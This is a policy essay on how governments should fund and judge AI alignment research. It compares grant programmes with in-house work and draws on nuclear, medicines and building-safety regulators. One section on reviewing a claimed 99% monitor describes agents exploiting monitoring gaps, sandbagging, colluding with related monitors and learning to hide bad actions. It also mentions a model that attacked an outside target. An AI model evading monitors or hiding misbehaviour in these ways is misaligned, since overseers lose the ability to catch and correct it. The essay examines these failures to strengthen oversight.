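The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design, which studies how to write rules so that people or machines pursuing their own aims still produce the result the rule-maker wants. They are also studying "memory design". Developers can make an AI system forget things on purpose, which an employer cannot do with a human worker. A system that forgot every earlier task might, for instance, find it harder to learn the difference between tests and real use, though it would also be less useful to anyone who wanted it to learn on the job. (That example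 is only an illustration, but the economists do want to study trade-offs between capability and safety.)

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers produce capable models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test whether it works at a meaningful scale, and then whether researchers can use its predictability to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. The benefit for alignment depends on the second step, which could easily fail even if the first succeeds.

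None of the three projects is a step in the alignment team's argument about debate, although LawZero's checker has something in common with it. The institute welcomed proposals outside its list of priorities, so the fund is a set of separate bets. This is looser than the alignment team's plan to find each gap in a safety case and pay a specialist to fill it.

It is too early to judge the grants. The institute has not reported any results in its announcements about the project, though grantees may have published their own. A six-month grant that began in March 2026 would have ended only in September, and the longest ones have more than a year left.

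The second round did not open as planned. By August 2026 the institute had announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on the project's website.

### The developers' money

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund. At the average grant size, that would pay for about 12 projects. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money did not create or influence any selection process and would only increase the number of "already-vetted" projects that could be funded. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, is helping to administer the grant.

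The timing supports OpenAI's account. The company announced its grant in the same month that the winners were announced, after experts had reviewed the proposals, so it had little chance to influence which ones reached the final stage. The promise covers selection but not publication, and the project's rules leave limits on publishing to be settled case by case, depending on who is paying. A clear rule that no developer may delay a grantee's findings would be better, especially if they might show that a developer's own method does not work.

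Anthropic will provide computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft appears to have published the value of its contribution or made a promise like OpenAI's. The project's advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and a Google DeepMind researcher.

A future funding round would be a harder test of these arrangements. An institute hoping for another £5.6 million from OpenAI would have a new reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it evaluates, even if OpenAI never asked for anything.

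### Grants and in-house work compared

| | Grants | In-house research |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nearly seven months from launch to announced awards | Staff already in post can start at once |
| Unreleased models | Not part of the support offered | Possible when a developer agrees |
| Talent | Researchers anywhere, who keep their jobs | Only people willing to join the institute |
| Control of direction | Strong before the award, weak afterwards | Managers can change course at any time |
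| Ease of stopping | Grants end on a set date, and the funder can review a failing project | Managers must move staff or wait for their contracts to end |
| If the institute changes course | Signed grants probably run to their end, but new ones may not follow | The team may shrink, close or leave |

In-house staff are faster mainly when something unexpected happens. After Mythos 5 attacked an outside target in August 2026, the institute's own researchers published an investigation in October. A grant competition launched on the day of the attack and run at the Alignment Project's pace would not have announced its winners until the following March. For a planned programme, the difference in speed is smaller because building a team also takes time. If an in-house researcher costs £200,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the £27 million would pay for 135 years of work, or a team of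 20 for nearly seven years. The institute would first have to recruit that team.

A weakness of grants is that developers may refuse to share their newest models with small groups that cannot protect them. This matters little for theory or for experiments that can use open-weight models. OpenAI wrote that research which depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for outsiders, but that in "many kinds of useful inquiry" companies have no special advantage. Most of the fund's theoretical projects fall into the second group.

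Some of the people who helped fund outside researchers now argue against spreading the money across many groups. Geoffrey Irving's new non-profit, Resolution, includes several researchers from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first. Its founders want one large organisation because they expect different kinds of alignment theory to fill gaps in each other. For example, one theory might show when in training to intervene and another what to aim for. If superintelligence is, say, three years away, separate groups that swap ideas every six months would have only six chances to combine their work, while colleagues who talk every week would have about 150.

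Irving and his colleagues are raising money for a large organisation, so they have a stake in this argument. They also accept that universities and smaller groups are better placed for some problems. And they argue for concentration, which a government could also achieve with one very large grant. Resolution chose not to be part of an AI company, partly because its staff "might need to yell" if they found only obstacles. They would have less freedom to do that in a government laboratory than in a non-profit, since civil servants usually need clearance to criticise policy in public.

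Resolution's founding also shows how easily an institute can lose in-house research. The alignment team's best-known members left even though no minister had cancelled its work. The institute still has an alignment programme and can recruit replacements, but a plan built around a few theorists' ideas is hard to hand over. The 60 grants do not depend on those people in the same way, although some grantees may have lost the sponsor who understood their project best. The departures may also help explain why the second round did not open, since the same team had run the first, but this is only a guess.

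Grants are easy to stop, which is useful when a project is going badly. If a team cannot finish its work, the funders hold a review and may end the grant or ask for some of the money back. The funding agreement also ends if a lead researcher moves to another university. These rules make grants a poor way to sustain a line of research for ten years, unless the institute keeps holding new rounds.

### Canada and ARIA

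Canada paid for four of the first-round grants through CIFAR, so it did not have to run its own international competition, and its researchers joined a larger programme with its own sponsors and computing credits. Other small institutes could do the same, but a country that relies on another's competition loses its place if that country cancels a round.

Britain's other public programme for funding outside researchers, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, had £59 million, about twice what the Alignment Project eventually raised. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Others work on fitting such systems into real organisations. ARIA pays all these teams to develop parts of one broad approach, rigorous mathematical assurance, whereas the Alignment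 Project backs economists, cognitive scientists and complexity theorists with little in common. Using one approach makes ARIA's projects easier to combine, but puts the programme at risk if that approach is wrong.

ARIA also supports the Alignment Project, so it and the institute are not rivals. But ARIA's existence makes it harder to argue that the British state would fund no alignment research if the institute stopped doing so.

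### Whether an institute should be a funder at all

Some people who want more research on AI safety, such as Cavanaugh and Camilleri, think the institute should not hand out grants. One practical reason is that grants take time from the staff who understand the subject. If a sponsor spent 20 minutes on each of the 800 first-stage forms, that would take about 267 hours, or a full week for seven people. Sixty hour-long monthly calls, each with two hours of reading and follow-up, would take 180 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. An institute with more than 100 technical staff can spare the time, but one with a dozen probably can't.

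The institute might also pay for work that others would have funded anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* shows that, for an earlier scheme called the Challenge Fund, the institute sought research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five criteria include no such test. But private money for the field was fairly scarce. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this work (and Transformer's own main funder), gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's first round was worth about three times that, so philanthropy is unlikely to have paid for most of it. Some of the partners' money might still have gone to alignment research without the institute, and the institute does not appear to have published how much of the £27 million came from taxpayers.

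Supporters of the fund reply that general research councils don't know enough about alignment to choose projects well. The councils' actions give this some support. UKRI put money into the institute's fund, and the head of EPSRC, the engineering and physical sciences research council, welcomed the arrangement as a way to coordinate their efforts. OpenAI chose the institute partly because it already had expert-reviewed proposals and experience running research grants.

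Still, the reply is only a reason for the institute's researchers to help choose the projects, not for the institute to hold the money. According to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a Cambridge University research centre, the institute's first grant scheme funded 20 projects on protecting society and infrastructure from AI risks, in partnership with EPSRC and Innovate UK, another public funder. A later alignment round could also be a partnership, in which the institute's researchers advise on proposals and a council signs the agreements and collects any donations from developers. The grants might take longer to arrange, and the institute would have less say over a project once it had started, but OpenAI would be giving its money to a body that does not test its models.

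## Whether a government needs its own researchers to judge others' work

Supporters of in-house research argue that officials cannot judge alignment research well unless some of their colleagues do it. A research council that awards grants still needs someone to tell it which proposals are good, and a minister who hears that a new model is safe needs someone to judge that claim.

### The smart-buyer argument

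The idea comes from government contracting. In *Contracting Fairness*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Donald Kettl (2016) said that a smart buyer specifies what it wants, chooses good suppliers and checks that it got what it paid for. He added that this takes "smart employees", and that an agency that relies too heavily on contractors for long-term work may lose the capacity to do its job.

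One of his examples is a private company that the US government hired to check the backgrounds of people who needed security clearances. Part of the company's pay depended on how many clearances it approved, and investigators later found that it had certified checks as complete when they were not. An outside assessor would face the same temptation if its income depended on how many AI models it passed.

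Kettl's *Sharing Power* argues that government often judges its purchases badly because it rarely buys in truly competitive markets. Alignment research is harder to buy than most things, since it has few sellers and no agreed test of quality. Defenders of the US military's own laboratories argue that having in-house scientists and engineers makes the military a "smart buyer" that can tell when a contractor's claims are wrong.

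British nuclear regulation has a similar idea, the "intelligent customer". According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a company that runs a nuclear site must be able to specify the work it buys, supervise it and decide whether to accept it. The guide lists disasters and construction problems that decisions about contractors directly contributed to, including the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion.

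In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) give a reason why a buyer would need to do research. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and that firms that do their own research are better at using other people's. A firm can't quickly buy this ability by hiring experts, because newcomers need time to learn how the firm works. If a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may no longer notice important developments there.

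Put together, the argument for an AI safety institute has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments must decide whether to fund, trust or act on technical work that other people do.
2. Those people often gain if the government thinks well of their work, so it cannot simply take their word.
3. Judging the work takes knowledge that people acquire mainly by doing similar work.
4. Outsiders cannot reliably supply that knowledge when the government needs it.
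5. Therefore a government needs some researchers of its own.

Few people would deny that governments depend on work done by others who have their own interests. They disagree about whether judging research requires doing it, and whether people outside government could do the judging.

Steven Kelman, who ran American federal procurement policy in the 1990s, argues in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that a buyer need not know how to make what it buys. It needs to be good at planning a purchase, choosing suppliers and managing the contract, which he regards as different skills from production. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation takes a middle position. It holds that a company that hires contractors to write a safety case must understand the case's limits, challenge the contractors and present the argument itself, but need not be able to do the detailed analysis.

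Cohen and Levinthal's evidence is also weaker than it first looks. They studied firms, which use knowledge to make products, whereas an institute mostly wants to know whether a claim is true. They tested their theory indirectly, by checking whether firms spend more on research when they have more to gain from learning. They also say a firm's own research matters less when outside knowledge is easy to absorb. Much alignment research is public, and a good computer scientist can follow a published proof without having written one.

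### Grants, safety cases and advice

An institute that awards grants can have active researchers judge work without employing them. The Alignment Project used both a panel and staff sponsors. Staff need to follow the field closely enough to choose suitable reviewers and to tell an honest failure from poor work, but they do not have to do alignment research themselves.

Deciding what research to ask for is harder. The UK institute's list of open problems came from its own researchers' attempt to write a safety case for debate. Someone who only read other people's papers might have listed topics that were already popular. This supports having a few researchers set a programme's direction, though they could be advisers on part-time contracts.

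Advising ministers takes breadth more than research skill. An adviser may have a day to explain whether a company's announcement matters, and will often have to say that nobody knows. IFP says that without enough experts, officials in Washington get infrequent briefings that tend to be general and sanitised. People who follow the research closely can do most of this work, but they need colleagues who understand them. Cohen and Levinthal warn that an organisation can't rely on a few "gatekeepers" who translate outside knowledge, because the people receiving it need some background too.

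Judging a safety case is the task most likely to need people who do research.

### A monitor that catches 99% of bad actions

Suppose a developer wants to let AI agents work inside the company with little supervision. The developer states in its safety case that a second model reads everything the agents do and catches 99% of bad actions. The 99% figure alone isn't enough to judge whether this is reassuring.

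| Question for the developer | Why it matters | Skill the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| How many bad actions did you test? | If the monitor caught 99 out of 100, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 94.6% | Statistics |
| Where did the bad actions come from? | Clumsy attacks are easy to catch | Experience of attacking AI systems |
| How often does the monitor flag harmless actions? | Staff may not have time to check every alarm | Statistics; knowledge of how the company handles alarms |
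| Does the monitor see every action? | An agent that finds a gap is never caught | Security engineering |
| How soon does someone respond? | An alarm after the data has left the company prevents nothing | Experience of running a security team |
| Did the agent try as hard as it could to avoid detection? | An agent that held back makes the monitor look better | Research on sandbagging and evaluation awareness |
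| Is the monitor a copy of the agent, or closely related to it? | It may share the agent's blind spots, or cooperate with it | Research on AI control |
| Did you train the agent to avoid setting off the monitor? | It may have learned to hide bad actions | Research on how training changes behaviour |

False alarms alone could undermine the claim. Suppose the agents take a million actions a day, ten of them bad, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and about ten real ones. If staff have time to check 500 alarms a day, chosen at random, they will find a bad action about once every two days. That is about 5% of the bad actions, even though the monitor flags 99% of them. Automatically blocking every flagged action would solve this, but it would also interrupt about 10,000 legitimate actions a day.

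The remaining 1%, like the rare errors of a model trained by debate, may not be random. An agent that can work out what the monitor misses can take only those actions, and the 99% figure then doesn't measure how often it would be caught.

Statisticians and security engineers, whom a testing institute already employs, could handle much of this review. They would have more trouble judging how training changed a model. Suppose a monitor's alarms fell from 50 a week to two after the developer retrained its agent. The agent may be misbehaving less or hiding its misbehavior better. A well-read reviewer would know to ask about this, but someone who had trained models to evade monitors would be better placed to design a test that distinguishes the two explanations, such as one that uses a second monitor that played no part in the training.

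The most convincing check would be for the institute's own staff to build an agent that tries to get past the monitor. If the agent succeeded in one attempt out of five, the developer would have to withdraw its claim about the monitor, however good its documentation. The staff would need to be able to do the research themselves, because reading about it gives little sense of what a competent attacker could achieve in a month. An institute limited to finding and explaining faults could still employ them, since they would leave the repairs to the developer.

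### The Building Research Establishment

The British government's building safety laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), became a commercial organisation in 1997, but the housing department kept paying it for advice on fire. In June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. It killed 72 people, according to the current housing ministry's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On*.

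The Grenfell Tower Inquiry reported on BRE and the department in 2024. One of BRE's contracts was to investigate real fires and tell the department whether its guidance was working. From 2006 to 2017 the budget was around £100,000 a year. It allowed 28 days a year for reports on typically a few hundred fires, or about 15 minutes a fire. In 2010 a fire spread up the cladding of Sudbury House, another London block. The cladding had the same kind of plastic core as Grenfell Tower's, but BRE's summary, based only on news reports, did not mention the cladding.

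BRE's final research reports under this contract from 2001 to 2015 all included the same statement that the regulations and guidance were effective overall. A 2005 report included it despite covering a fire at a block in Salford that had shown the guidance did not stop builders from using panels with combustible cores. A smart buyer would have asked why that fire had not changed the conclusion.

The department had little expertise of its own. Brian Martin, a central figure in its fire guidance until 2017, had been a carpenter, a site manager and a building control officer, and had no qualifications in fire engineering. For nine years he divided his time between BRE and the department. The inquiry could not tell whether anyone had recognised the risk that this arrangement would let the department's interests influence the advice it was buying.

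BRE sometimes told the department, its client, less than it told others. After a fatal fire at a Scottish block of flats in 1999, BRE tested the panels for the local council and found that they were highly unlikely ever to have met the required standard, Class 0. It left this finding out of its report to the department. The inquiry thought the omission was probably deliberate, but could not establish who was responsible or why.

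This supports the view that a state needs people who can question what it buys. It is weaker evidence that those people must do research, because some of the worst failures happened while the government still owned its laboratory, BRE. Class 0 describes how a material's surface behaves in a fire, and a panel with that rating can still have a core that burns. After a fire in 1991, BRE's investigators confused surface performance with combustibility. In 1994 BRE scientist Raymond Connolly tested ten cladding systems at full scale and found that small tests of the kind behind Class 0 did not reflect the danger. Despite this good research from the government's own laboratory, the department left Class 0 in its guidance for more than 20 years.

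Officials also failed to pass on what they knew. In 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that all cladding be non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. Officials' advice to the minister in 2000 did not explain this recommendation clearly enough for him to question their response to it. In 2012, when the government was determined to cut regulation, the department told BRE not to volunteer policy recommendations. More researchers would not have solved these problems, and an AI institute would not be much use if its experts could not speak frankly to ministers.

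The comparison with AI fails in another way. Fire scientists knew how to test a wall, so the department could have had a reliable answer if it had listened. An institute's alignment researchers may be able to say only that a developer's argument has a gap that nobody knows how to fill. That would still be useful for a minister to know before relying on the argument.

The Grenfell inquiry recommended a new construction regulator and a chief construction adviser with enough money and staff to advise the government, according to The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings*. The adviser's role is closer to an expert reader's than to a laboratory director's.

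### Readers, secondments and panels

A government could try to get the same judgement more cheaply by employing a few people to read the research full time, borrowing specialists from universities, and convening a panel when a difficult safety case arrives. This would work well for published research, and a panel could draw on more kinds of expertise than any institute employs.

Panels are less suitable for confidential safety cases that need a quick answer. Many of the best-qualified people work for the developers, used to work for them, or take their grants. Others would need clearance to see the evidence, and a professor who is teaching cannot spend six weeks attacking a company's monitor. A private assessor could do that, but the government would then need someone able to judge the assessor's work.

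Secondments keep skills current, since borrowed researchers come straight from the field and can return to it. ONR accepts borrowed staff but says direct employment is generally the most secure source of expertise. It wants companies that rely on a parent company's staff to make sure those staff can't all leave without a plan for replacing them. IFP regards borrowed staff as a stopgap for the American centre and doubts they would be enough even for a small version of it. Its plan for a fully funded centre still sets aside an amount equal to 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants to bring in outside specialists.

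A government would probably do best to use panels to judge grants and questions of theory, and permanent staff to judge safety cases. If so, the need to judge others' work supports some kinds of in-house research much more than others. Staff who train deceptive models and attack monitors learn things that help them judge a developer's claims. Proving theorems about debate helps much less, unless a developer bases its safety case on debate.

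### How large a team

If five developers each submitted three safety cases a year, and each case took four people six weeks to review, the reviews would take 360 person-weeks, or about eight full-time staff. If reviewers spent half their time on their own research to keep their skills up, the institute would need 16.

The range of skills needed suggests a similar number. ONR warns companies about relying on one person for essential work. An institute with three people in each of five fields, such as control, sandbagging, interpretability, training and theory, would have 15 people and could still cover every field if one of them resigned.

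IFP estimates that a technical post costs the American centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Sixteen posts would cost $5.6 million, more than a third of the centre's $15 million budget, before any spending on computing power. At £200,000 each, the same team would cost the UK institute £3.2 million, about 5% of its annual budget. A larger programme of alignment research would need a justification other than judging others' work, such as companies and universities neglecting a problem. An institute with a dozen staff could not afford even a team of sixteen, and would do better to lend one or two specialists to a joint review with a larger institute.

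## What the research arms of other regulators show

Regulators of nuclear power, medicines and workplaces also have to judge safety claims from companies with a stake in the outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the biologics centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) all employ their own scientists to help, and have been deciding for decades how much research a regulator should do.

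### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1975 one American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both developed nuclear power and regulated the companies that used it. Critics increasingly said these jobs conflicted. In 1974 Congress passed a law abolishing the commission and giving development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

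Congress gave the new regulator a research staff that the old regulators had lacked, so the separation is a weaker precedent for keeping alignment research out of a testing institute than it first appears. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the administration had wanted the regulator to rely on ERDA's staff and outside contractors for safety research. The committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete, so it added a research office whose director would rank equally with the directors responsible for reactor safety and for protecting nuclear material from theft.

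The old commission's 54 reactor safety researchers were managers who paid contractors to do the experiments, mostly in laboratories the commission owned. The laboratories went to ERDA rather than to the new office, but the senators expected most of the 54 to move to the regulator and have full access to the laboratories. ERDA also kept some safety researchers for the new reactors it was developing.

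Much of the old commission's conflict was about money and attention. Its development work was many times larger than its regulatory work, and the commissioners divided their time accordingly. Its staff could still be frank, as when an internal study found the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate".

An AI safety institute with an alignment team has a milder conflict of interest than the old commission had, since it sells no models and the team is a small part of its staff. The most ambitious version of a "CERN for AI" would be the closest match to the commission if it also tested other developers' models.

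The senators also worried that ERDA, which inherited most of its staff from the old commission, would favour nuclear power over other sources of energy. Their bill barred it from giving any technology unwarranted priority. They also wanted its two top officials to have backgrounds not tied to one technology, which would rule out anyone who had worked mostly on nuclear power. A government could apply the same rule to whoever chooses an institute's alignment projects, but that would probably have stopped Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the alignment technique called debate, from leading the UK institute's alignment research.

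### What the NRC may research

*42 U.S.C. § 5841 (Establishment and transfers)* assigns the NRC research "for the purpose of confirmatory assessment" related to licensing and other regulation. Roughly, the company has to show that its reactor is safe, and the NRC checks. If a company calculates that its emergency cooling would stop the fuel from overheating after a pipe burst, the NRC's researchers could repeat the calculation with their own computer model or pay a laboratory to burst a pipe in a test rig, but they would not design a better reactor for the company.

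Section 205 of the U.S. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* lets the research office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) do research itself or contract for it. Other federal agencies must supply research at cost when the NRC asks, and must give it access to their facilities so it can build expertise. A similar right would let an AI institute use its government's supercomputers without owning one.

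Congress soon loosened the limit. In December 1977, it required the NRC to draw up a long-term plan for developing "new or improved safety systems" for nuclear plants (U.S. Code, 2016). So even the standard example of confirmatory research includes some planning of remedies. However, this is a better precedent for safeguards research than for alignment research. Alignment training changes the AI model itself, while a filter can protect a model without changing it, just as engineers can improve a reactor's emergency cooling without redesigning the whole reactor.

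The NRC also had to decide where reviewing a company's work ended and research began. In 1997 its commissioners directed the research office to do most of the confirmatory research then spread across the agency (NRC, 1997). Staff interpreted this narrowly, treating the assessment of a licensee's methods as ordinary work for the offices that regulate licensees rather than as research (NRC, 1998). The activities they recommended moving added up to 1.4 full-time posts and $487,000 in contracts.

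An AI institute could use the same distinction. Reading a developer's safety case would be review, and running a new experiment to test one of its steps would be confirmatory research.

### A shrinking budget

Congress was generous to the NRC's research at first. A bill it passed in 1976 authorised $20.9 million more for research in 1977 than the White House had requested, according to a memorandum in the Ford Presidential Library (1976). Adjusted for inflation, that increase alone would be worth about $88 million in 2019. The whole research budget for 2019 was $79.6 million, according to the NRC (2019). (An authorisation is a ceiling, so the NRC may not have received all the extra money in 1977.)

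In 2001, the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, said that research funds had been falling for "the past decade and longer", according to the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings*. The agency later ended some fire research to save $935,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained that the chairman at the time had signed a waiver to spend far more than the usual federal limit of $500,000 on a conference.

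A regulator's research arm can be easy to cut, because the agency can go on issuing licences without it for years before anyone notices a difference. Some governments close the research arm entirely, as the US did with the Environmental Protection Agency's research office.

The NRC's 2019 research budget paid for 208 full-time posts, and a little over half of it went on contracts. So the NRC was still buying much of its research 45 years after Congress gave it a research staff. This supports the previous section's argument that a government needs some researchers of its own to buy research well, but gives little support to the idea that they must do most of the work.

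Outsiders have reviewed the programme repeatedly. In 1997 the commissioners asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, to examine the need for the research, its scope and its balance. The committee published its first *Review and Evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program* (1998) and then a new volume roughly every two years. The eleventh volume (2014) still assessed whether each programme was justified. At the 2001 meeting the commissioners also heard from a panel of speakers from an electricity company, the industry's research institute, the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group. Putting industry and its critics on the same panel is a simple way to find out whether a research programme has come to favour either side.

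Such reviews can show whether a regulator's research addresses questions its licensing staff need answered. They can't easily show how many licensing decisions would have been worse without that research, which is what a government deciding whether to copy the NRC would most want to know.

### Scientists who also review vaccines

The FDA's Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research oversees vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. Unlike the NRC, which put its research in one office, the centre has some scientists both do research and review products. A scientist might spend part of the week in the laboratory and the rest judging whether a company's manufacturing process and supporting data are sound. The FDA counts 425 research staff at the centre, including about 65 lead scientists.

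The FDA says that this keeps reviewers familiar with the techniques behind the data that companies submit. Companies still develop the products and run the trials, but the centre's research is broader than the NRC's confirmatory work, ranging from basic science to studies of particular products.

Some of the centre's research bears directly on decisions. Its statisticians have studied what would happen if the FDA made people at risk of transmitting HIV wait a year before donating blood, instead of banning them for life. They also worked on software to extract information from written reports of side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, so that staff could spot problems with a licensed product sooner.

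The most favourable verdict came in the FDA Science Board's *Review of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) Research Programs* (2017), in which a subcommittee called the practice of having reviewers also do research "extraordinarily effective". The subcommittee believed that this made them better reviewers and helped the centre recruit good scientists. People interviewed for another assessment told the FDA that the practice improved both the research and the reviews.

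The subcommittee also found that urgent work tended to displace research. Emergencies such as Ebola and Zika could leave some programmes short of staff for long periods. The subcommittee suggested protecting some of the scientists' time for research and offering them sabbaticals in university laboratories. It was unsure how the centre as a whole set its priorities, since individual branches and offices seemed to make most of the choices.

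This problem would probably be worse at an AI institute. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four new models in about three weeks. Alignment researchers who also tested new models might do little research that month, and they would have no quiet period to catch up in, because developers release models all year. An institute that wants its researchers to test models should set aside their research time in advance.

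The biologics centre's record is less useful as evidence about neutrality. A scientist who has spent years on one way of making vaccines could be too kind to a company that uses it, just as an alignment researcher who has worked on debate could favour a developer that uses it. According to the FDA, outsiders review each of the centre's laboratories every four years. This should catch poor research but not necessarily a lenient product review. The 2017 subcommittee's general findings cover workload and planning but not bias. That is weak evidence that bias was rare, because the FDA had asked the subcommittee about the value of the research, gaps in expertise and chances to collaborate, not about bias. The subcommittee recommended working more closely with the private sector.

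The evidence that research improved the centre's decisions is also weaker than the praise suggests. The subcommittee relied on site visits, teleconferences and material that the centre supplied. The centre's staff wrote *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science to Enhance Development and Regulation* (2017), which collects examples of research that supported its decisions. A better test would compare the centre with parts of the FDA where reviewers do no research. Researchers could count how often each had to withdraw a product or add a serious warning after approval, though they would have to adjust for differences in product risk.

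### The laboratory at Buxton

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces workplace safety law in Britain. Its science centre is on a 550-acre site at Buxton, in Derbyshire, with room for fire and explosion tests. According to HSE's *Science and research FAQs*, specialists there and at two other sites do most of its research. HSE contracts some out to universities, consultants and private firms, but it awards no research grants.

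Much of this work checks whether an accepted test or standard is good enough. A 2017 report in HSE's *Research Report Series* examines whether a test of how well materials resist jet fires still applies to severe releases. In a jet fire, fuel escaping under pressure burns like a blowtorch. Industrial News' *HSE science review showcases world of work case studies* reports that HSE scientists more recently ran experiments on the standards for liquid hydrogen tanks, which companies still design and build.

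AI institutes would call this HSE work evaluation science. Just as a material that passes the jet-fire test may fail in a worse fire, a model that behaves well in standard scenarios may misbehave in harder ones. HSE's work shows that a regulator's research can be useful without involving product design.

Unlike the American bodies, HSE gets part of its research funding from commercial sources and tries to share the cost of studies with the industries concerned. The HSE science centre describes its work as providing solutions "for our clients". This could make its scientists reluctant to upset a paying customer, and similar pressure may have affected the Building Research Establishment's advice after it left government. HSE has kept its laboratory inside the regulator, so at least its scientists and inspectors have the same employer. But the examples of success come mostly from HSE itself,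 and they show only that its scientists answer practical questions, not how much worse its decisions would be if it bought all its research from outside.

### What confirmatory alignment research would look like

At the NRC, the biologics centre and HSE, the company generally develops the product and makes the first case that it is safe. The regulator's scientists then check that case and extend it to conditions the company did not test. There are exceptions, such as the 1977 clause.

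An AI institute could do the same with a developer's claim about alignment. Suppose a developer announces that a new kind of training cuts the rate at which its agents attack outsiders by 95%. Institute staff could take a small, a medium and a large open-weight model, train each to attack outsiders, and make three copies of each. They would leave the first copy alone, give the second some unrelated training to check whether any further training reduces the attacks, and give the third the developer's training. They would then run each copy 500 times on the developer's test scenarios and 500 times on scenarios the developer had never seen.

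The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Model | Attacks with no further training | Attacks after unrelated training | Attacks after the developer's training, developer's scenarios | Attacks after the developer's training, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 38% | 2% | 4% |
| Medium | 40% | 37% | 2% | 8% |
| Large | 40% | 39% | 2% | 16% |

The developer's claim holds on its own scenarios, where attacks fall from 40% to 2%, a cut of 95%. The comparison with unrelated training shows that the improvement comes from the method. On new scenarios, the cut is 90% for the small model, 80% for the medium one and 60% for the large one. With 500 runs each, the margin of error on the 60% figure is about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

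This should worry a developer that plans to use the method on a much larger model. It would not prove that the method fails at the frontier, since three models are too few to establish a trend and the largest might differ from the others in ways other than size. Staff would want to repeat the training several times, because two copies trained the same way can turn out differently.

The experiment would take 9,000 test runs. At $1 a run, which is plausible for short tasks on open-weight models, they would cost $9,000, which even a small institute could afford. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run, they would cost about $1.5 million.

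The institute would have trained models and learned something about alignment, but the developer would still be responsible for the method and for improving it. Staff would have no invention of their own to defend when they later tested the developer's next model. They might still become attached to their criticism and, for example, doubt a repaired version for too long, but the developer could publish its own results in reply.

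The experiment depends on the developer explaining its method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and a developer that considers its training a trade secret may refuse.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear company needs a licence and a vaccine maker needs approval, so their regulators can refuse to decide until they have seen the evidence. The regulators' research informs a decision that the company cannot ignore. Most AI institutes have no such power, so a developer could ignore a bad result from the experiment above. The comparison fits the EU's AI Office better, since it is a regulator.

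Conflicts of interest are also less serious at an AI safety institute because its researchers cannot approve anything, whereas an NRC official who favoured a reactor design could help to license it.

AI also changes faster than the technologies these regulators oversee. In 2019 the NRC's research office spent 85% of its budget on reactors already in operation. A reactor can run for decades, so a two-year study of one can remain useful for a long time. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 within months, so a two-year study of either would describe a model that few people still used. An institute would do better to study training methods, which developers may use for several generations of models.

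The biologics centre is a closer match here, since biology also moves quickly. In March 1996, an FDA Science Board subcommittee began considering how the agency's reviews could keep up in an era of "extraordinarily rapid scientific advancements". The 2017 subcommittee was still recommending a better process for spotting new technologies early. Research staff evidently help a regulator keep up, but they do not remove the difficulty.

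The most serious difference is that nobody has solved alignment. Nuclear engineers also had unsolved problems in 1974. The Senate committee considered the performance of emergency cooling a key concern, and the amended Act required the NRC to give Congress a plan for unresolved safety issues by January 1978. But engineers understood the physics well enough to say what a safe reactor must do, and a designer who was unsure could add thicker walls or a spare pump. Alignment researchers have no accepted test of success for very capable models and no obvious way to add a similar safety margin.

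Confirmatory research needs a claim to confirm, and developers already make claims about how often today's models misbehave, which an institute can check. For much more capable systems, if the UK institute's directors are right, developers may have little more than hopes to offer. An institute that waited for a finished method might wait a long time. The institute could usefully check methods still being developed, such as debate, but the more closely its staff worked with the inventors, the more its position would resemble theirs.

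The NRC could leave development to others partly because Congress had funded other agencies to do it. The Senate committee put federal energy research at $1.82 billion for 1975, and ERDA was to run most of the programmes. A government that copied the NRC's limits for its AI institute would have to decide whether companies and universities were doing enough or whether it also needed a development agency like ERDA. Britain's ARIA could play that role on a small scale, but its Safeguarded AI programme backs a single broad approach, whereas the senators of 1974 tried to stop ERDA from favouring one technology.

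## Alignment research that suits a state

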